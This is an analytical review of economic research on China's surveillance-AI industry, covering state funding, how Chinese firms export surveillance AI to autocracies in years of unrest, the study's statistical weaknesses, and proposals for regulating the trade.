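The AI-tocracy team sees parallels in Soviet aerospace, imperial German chemistry and democratic programs such as DARPA's, but does not test them. These cases fit the idea that state demand and money can advance a technology. They offer little support for the argument about data, since surveillance footage does not help develop rockets or dyes. That argument fits better where governments, including democratic ones, hold data that companies cannot easily get, such as health records and satellite images. The 2022 data study gives the example of a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon, which could help Amazon develop commercial products.

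Even in China, the growth of the facial-recognition industry may have drawn engineers and money away from other kinds of AI or from other fields. Beraja and colleagues could not tell whether it did, because they studied only facial-recognition firms. The 2021 model predicts such a shift toward data-intensive software if that software can easily replace other products.

It is also unclear how much the findings apply to language models, which learn mainly from text and have little use for police video. No study appears to have tested whether government data or contracts helped China's language-model developers. State funding is better documented. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024, after foreign and private investors pulled back. In January 2025 the government set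 up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund for early-stage companies.

China already had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical. This rush followed the release of ChatGPT and came too early for the 2025 fund to explain it, though older government funds were already investing in AI. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the result "a significant waste of resources." Wang argues that the competition was wasteful for investors but good for the industry. It helped cut the price of using the models by more than 90 percent. By March 2026, Chinese models made up about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

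Wang's account draws on interviews and market figures, and does not compare similar companies with and without state money. That comparison may be getting harder to make. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* reports that about one in three Chinese startups received direct state investment between 2019 and 2023, and quotes a state investor who said, only half joking, that state capital was behind virtually every fund.

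## Does China's trade in surveillance AI strengthen autocracy abroad?

Chinese firms that won police contracts became more likely to export, though very few did. If their foreign customers include autocrats facing unrest, AI-tocracy could have effects well beyond China. There is fairly good evidence that China's surveillance AI reaches autocracies and weak democracies more than America's does, and some evidence that those countries buy it in years of unrest. Little is known about whether the technology then helps their rulers stay in power.

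### Counting the deals

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a list of AI deals from public announcements, because customs records have no category for AI. They began with the bibliography of a 2019 report on AI surveillance by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Of its 1,300 sources, 313 described deals. The team then searched the websites of every company in the report, along with news about them, and found another 15,351 sources. Software picked out the buyer, the seller and the year, and a person checked each deal. To avoid relying on Carnegie's choice of companies, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI firms in a financial database.

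The list has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. One is a Huawei "Safe City" system for Laos. Another is Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets, which suggests that the list extends beyond facial recognition. The list also includes sales to private companies, on the grounds that many of these are subcontracts for governments.

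The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies. Within this group, China made 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 with 57. For comparison, the team used United Nations customs data on 16 categories of advanced goods, such as steam turbines and radioactive materials. Because deal counts are hard to compare with customs values, the team mostly recorded only whether one country had sold any of a product to another.

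### China's "comparative advantage"

The study's main estimate of China's advantage in surveillance AI is 0.474. The paper describes this as Chinese exports of surveillance AI being 47.4 percentage points more likely than Chinese exports of other advanced goods, but the number actually compares two gaps:

0.474 = (China's rate for AI − China's rate for other goods) − (other exporters' rate for AI − other exporters' rate for other goods)

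The rate here is the share of possible buyers that bought anything. For other exporters, the rate is 35.6 points lower for surveillance AI than for other goods. China's gap is 47.4 points higher than theirs, so its rate is about 12 points higher for surveillance AI than for other goods. Even this 12-point gap is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports that China sells surveillance AI to mature democracies less often than it sells them other advanced goods.

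Most of China's 47-point advantage reflects how little surveillance AI other countries export. Only 33 countries in the main sample export any. When the team compared China with the United States alone, the advantage fell to about 17 points, which better measures China's lead over its main competitor.

The data are also mismatched, because customs officials record almost any shipment of turbines, while a surveillance deal is counted only if somebody publicized it. This doesn't bias the estimate if firms from all countries are equally open about their sales, but if Chinese firms publicize theirs more, the estimate is too high.

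### Who buys from China?

With controls for income and distance, China sells advanced goods other than surveillance AI about equally to mature democracies and to autocracies and weak democracies. Relative to those goods, China is about 22 percentage points more likely to have sold surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points. The equivalent figure for the United States is −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

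China's surveillance AI deals are split about evenly between mature democracies and a second group, autocracies and weak democracies, so most Chinese surveillance AI doesn't go to autocrats. About three-quarters of American deals are with mature democracies. Counting deals from all exporters, mature democracies average 18.2 each, and countries in the second group average 8.5. China's even split stands out because autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer, so one would expect them to buy less.

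Factors other than regime type also predict who buys. The team ran the same test on 167 other national characteristics, one at a time. The difference was 29 points for countries with high energy production and 24 points for those with a large labor force, both slightly more than for regime type. None of the 167 is a crime rate, a serious omission because buyers usually give crime as their reason for buying.

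### Buying in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues also followed autocracies and weak democracies over time. When unrest rises by one standard deviation, the chance of a surveillance AI deal with China in the same year rises by 7 to 10 percentage points. There is no similar increase two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. The simplest estimate is not significant at the 5 percent level, and the estimates that allow for each country's own trend are right at the threshold.

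Mature democracies do not buy more surveillance AI from China when they have unrest. When autocracies and weak democracies have unrest, they don't import more of China's other advanced goods or receive more Chinese construction investment, but they do import more Chinese arms. A general increase in trade with China is therefore unlikely to explain why they import more of its surveillance AI during unrest. The pattern suggests that the buyers are looking for ways to keep control.

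The timing is less clear than within China, where the team had quarterly records. The paper's abstract describes the purchases as "following domestic unrest," but annual data cannot show whether the purchases or the unrest came first within a year. Large contracts can take months to negotiate, so some negotiations may have started before the unrest did.

The measure of "unrest" is also very broad. It covers 18.4 million events in the GDELT news database, including sanctions, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. GDELT has a poor record of identifying real protests, so the measure may partly reflect how much political conflict the news reported.

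Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman made a stronger claim in a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, writing that when these governments face unrest, they turn to China for the technology but not to the United States. In the paper, the estimate for American sales is also positive, but it is so imprecise that American sales might respond to unrest as strongly as Chinese sales do.

### What happened to elections

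To measure political decline, the team used an index of election quality, which covers whether elections were fair and peaceful, whether the media were biased and whether monitors could attend. They tested whether countries that had imported more surveillance AI during years of high unrest saw their scores fall further between 2005–2007 and the end of the study period, more than a decade later. The table shows the results for each additional standard deviation of these imports, without controls.

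| Buyers | Deals | Change in election index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | All surveillance AI from China | −0.556 | 0.209 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | "Smart city" systems from China | −0.206 | 0.240 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | All surveillance AI from the US | −0.671 | 0.360 |
| Mature democracies | All surveillance AI from China | 0.091 | 0.026 |

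The first result is large compared with the index's typical variation among these countries, about 0.6, and it holds with the team's controls. But it is based on only 46 countries. For smart-city systems, where the buyer is explicitly a government, the decline is much smaller and could easily be zero, so the paper overstates the similarity between the two results.

According to the commentary, elections became less fair, less peaceful and less credible. In the comparison between the start and end of the period, the decline comes mainly from less peaceful elections and poorer monitoring, and the measure of fairness barely changes. In a second analysis, which follows countries year by year, elections do become less fair, and there is a decline after smart-city purchases too, but there is no clear change in monitoring.

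The results of the two methods agree most clearly on elections, which became less peaceful. The measure of peacefulness partly depends on whether riots or protests followed the vote, so unrest appears on both sides of the comparison. The overall result holds when the team controls for total unrest, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused the decline. They think a government that wants more control buys surveillance technology and undermines elections at the same time, so the two are "joint outcomes." The American result fits this explanation. If elections also deteriorate in countries that buy from the United States during unrest, the buyer's intentions probably matter more than where the technology comes from.

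The team also looked at which autocracies and weak democracies later became consolidated democracies. Among those that had imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest, 1 of 21 did. Among the rest, 5 of 23 did. The difference is large, but by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a difference at least this unusual would occur about 19 percent of the time by chance. Two more transitions in the first group would have removed most of the difference.

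Unlike the team's work on Chinese prefectures, the trade study does not examine whether the technology reduces unrest in the countries that import it, which would be the most direct test of whether it strengthens autocracy there.

### Is it what China sells or what buyers want?

American companies may be more embarrassed than Chinese ones about selling to dictators and so keep quiet about it, which would make American sales look more skewed toward democracies than they are. Beraja and colleagues reply that companies publicize even awkward deals, and they show an American company's announcement of a sale to Kuwait. China's comparative advantage also remains the same when they leave out the United States. Silence among American firms could still exaggerate the contrast between the two countries, but it cannot explain the 22-point difference in China's own sales.

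Chinese companies, by contrast, are tempted to overstate their exports. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, notes that Huawei claimed to serve over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions, at least twice as many countries as Western analysts had found. Greitens's own dataset, which excludes simple camera purchases, shows Chinese surveillance platforms in at least 80 countries by 2019. That is close to the trade study's 83, although both counts rely on public reports.

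China has more deals than the United States in all three sets of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain, ranging from 13 to 57 percent. The introduction to a draft that Brookings published (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gives 201 Chinese deals and 128 American ones. The current text gives 238 and 211, while the averages in its summary table imply about 190 and 160.

Counting deals also gives a small pilot the same weight as a national system. The team knows the value of only about 5 percent of the contracts. The median value is similar for Chinese deals ($22.5 million) and others ($21.5 million), but the contracts with published values may not be typical.

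American restrictions on selling surveillance AI don't seem to explain why China's sales lean toward autocracies and weak democracies. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have announced such restrictions, which could have left the market to China, but the first of these was Microsoft's in 2018. Before then, China's sales already leaned toward autocracies and weak democracies by about 17 points, though this is significant only at the 10 percent level, while American sales leaned toward mature democracies by 23 points.

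The team repeated the analysis using only deals from the Carnegie report, and the figures for China match those for deals before 2018 to three decimal places. The paper does not explain why, so these should not count as two independent checks.

Subsidies are harder to rule out. Countries that receive more Chinese aid are not noticeably more likely to buy surveillance AI, and controlling for aid barely changes the result. But the team has no data on hidden export subsidies and does not test whether Chinese systems are cheaper. Autocracies and weak democracies that invest little in their own AI buy more from China, which could reflect commercial need as much as politics.

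### Is China exporting authoritarianism?

American politicians described the trade in these terms before the study appeared. At a congressional hearing in May 2019, Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House intelligence committee, warned that Chinese exports give countries the tools to copy Beijing's model of control. An article in War on the Rocks replied that selling the technology is not the same as trying to make other countries more like China, and that local politics matter more than Chinese strategy.

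Greitens found support for both supply and demand explanations. Countries that are strategically important to China are more likely to adopt its platforms, but so are countries with high crime rates. A country's level of democracy makes little difference to whether it adopts them, and the adopters include France and Germany.

This is mostly compatible with the trade study, despite the apparent contradiction. China's deals are split about evenly between the two groups of countries, but the trade study's 22-point difference appears when the team adjusts for income and compares surveillance AI with other goods. Adding crime rates to that analysis would show how much of the difference comes from ordinary policing.

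The Philippines is an example of how the motives mix. During Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, the government agreed to a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company, with a target of cutting crime by 15 percent. A Chinese state bank was to lend about 94 percent of the cost. Chinese financing and local concern about crime both helped the project along, but the argument over whether to build it continued after the signing, with Philippine legislators objecting on privacy and security grounds.

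*Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (Jili, 2026) makes a similar point about Kenya. After Al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at Nairobi's Westgate mall in 2013, Huawei's Safe City system let the government show the public that it was acting. Chinese lenders and suppliers offered financing, installation, training and maintenance in one package, and the rushed loans weakened competition and public scrutiny. Jili sees limited evidence that such systems have meaningfully reduced crime or terrorism. He also accepts that governments can buy them for legitimate reasons and then use them against protesters.

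Jili also objects to treating China as a special case. Western firms have long sold spyware and other surveillance tools, so many governments see American warnings as an attempt to beat China in a contest. The trade study partly supports Jili's objection, finding that unrest in the buyer's country helps predict its purchases and that the decline in elections may be just as large when the technology is American. But the study also suggests that China matters as a supplier, because no other exporter has both such a large advantage in surveillance AI and such a strong tilt toward selling it to autocracies and weak democracies.

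### Regulating the trade

In the Brookings draft, Beraja and colleagues proposed treating surveillance AI like other products whose trade harms people outside the deal. They compared it to goods made with child labor when firms train it on data that a state collected for repression, and to pollution when the buyer uses it to take away people's rights. They also noted that it has harmless and harmful uses, like the dual-use technologies that governments already control because they have both civilian and military applications. The 2024 commentary repeated these comparisons and called for tighter regulation of AI trade.

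These models differ in who would have to act. Dual-use controls depend on the exporter, and China has little reason to restrict a trade it leads. The child-labor model is more practical because importing countries can apply it themselves. Mature democracies account for about half of China's deals, so they could refuse products that firms developed with data from repression. But they would have to find out which products those are, and China could still sell to everyone else. The team says countries must be able to commit credibly to enforcing the rules, but does not explain how they could do so.

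Greitens recommends focusing on demand instead. City officials often decide what to buy, and they care more about crime than about great-power rivalry, so American warnings should address the problems these officials face. Greitens also wants the United States to promote its own technical standards, since Chinese companies are already trying to shape global rules.

Think tanks have given the study much of its policy audience. Besides Brookings, the British defense institute RUSI published *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, a short article by three of the economists, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman. Its title makes a stronger claim than the paper, which says only that China "may be" doing so. It is not clear that any government has based a law or an export rule on the study.

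The trade data end in 2021, so they cannot show whether the pattern has continued. More recent evidence mostly concerns police cooperation. Greitens (2025) told a US congressional commission that China provides surveillance technology and police training as part of a security approach that prioritizes regime survival. Greitens and co-authors counted at least 205 police and security agreements between China and more than 74 countries since 2006, according to the Strauss Center's summary of their 2026 paper. The center also reported in October 2026 that China had built police training facilities in at least four countries, including Costa Rica, a democracy. These ties could make it easier to sell surveillance systems, but they are not evidence of sales.

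The United States has mainly tried to limit the Chinese companies. By 2020, it had sanctioned the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua over abuses in Xinjiang (Greitens, 2020). In September 2026, TechCentral's *US in move to counter Huawei in Africa* reported that the Trump administration was seeking to counter Huawei's expansion in Africa. Sanctions may have limited effect even on surveillance projects inside China. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026) used government and corporate records to trace surveillance purchases in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found supply networks designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls.
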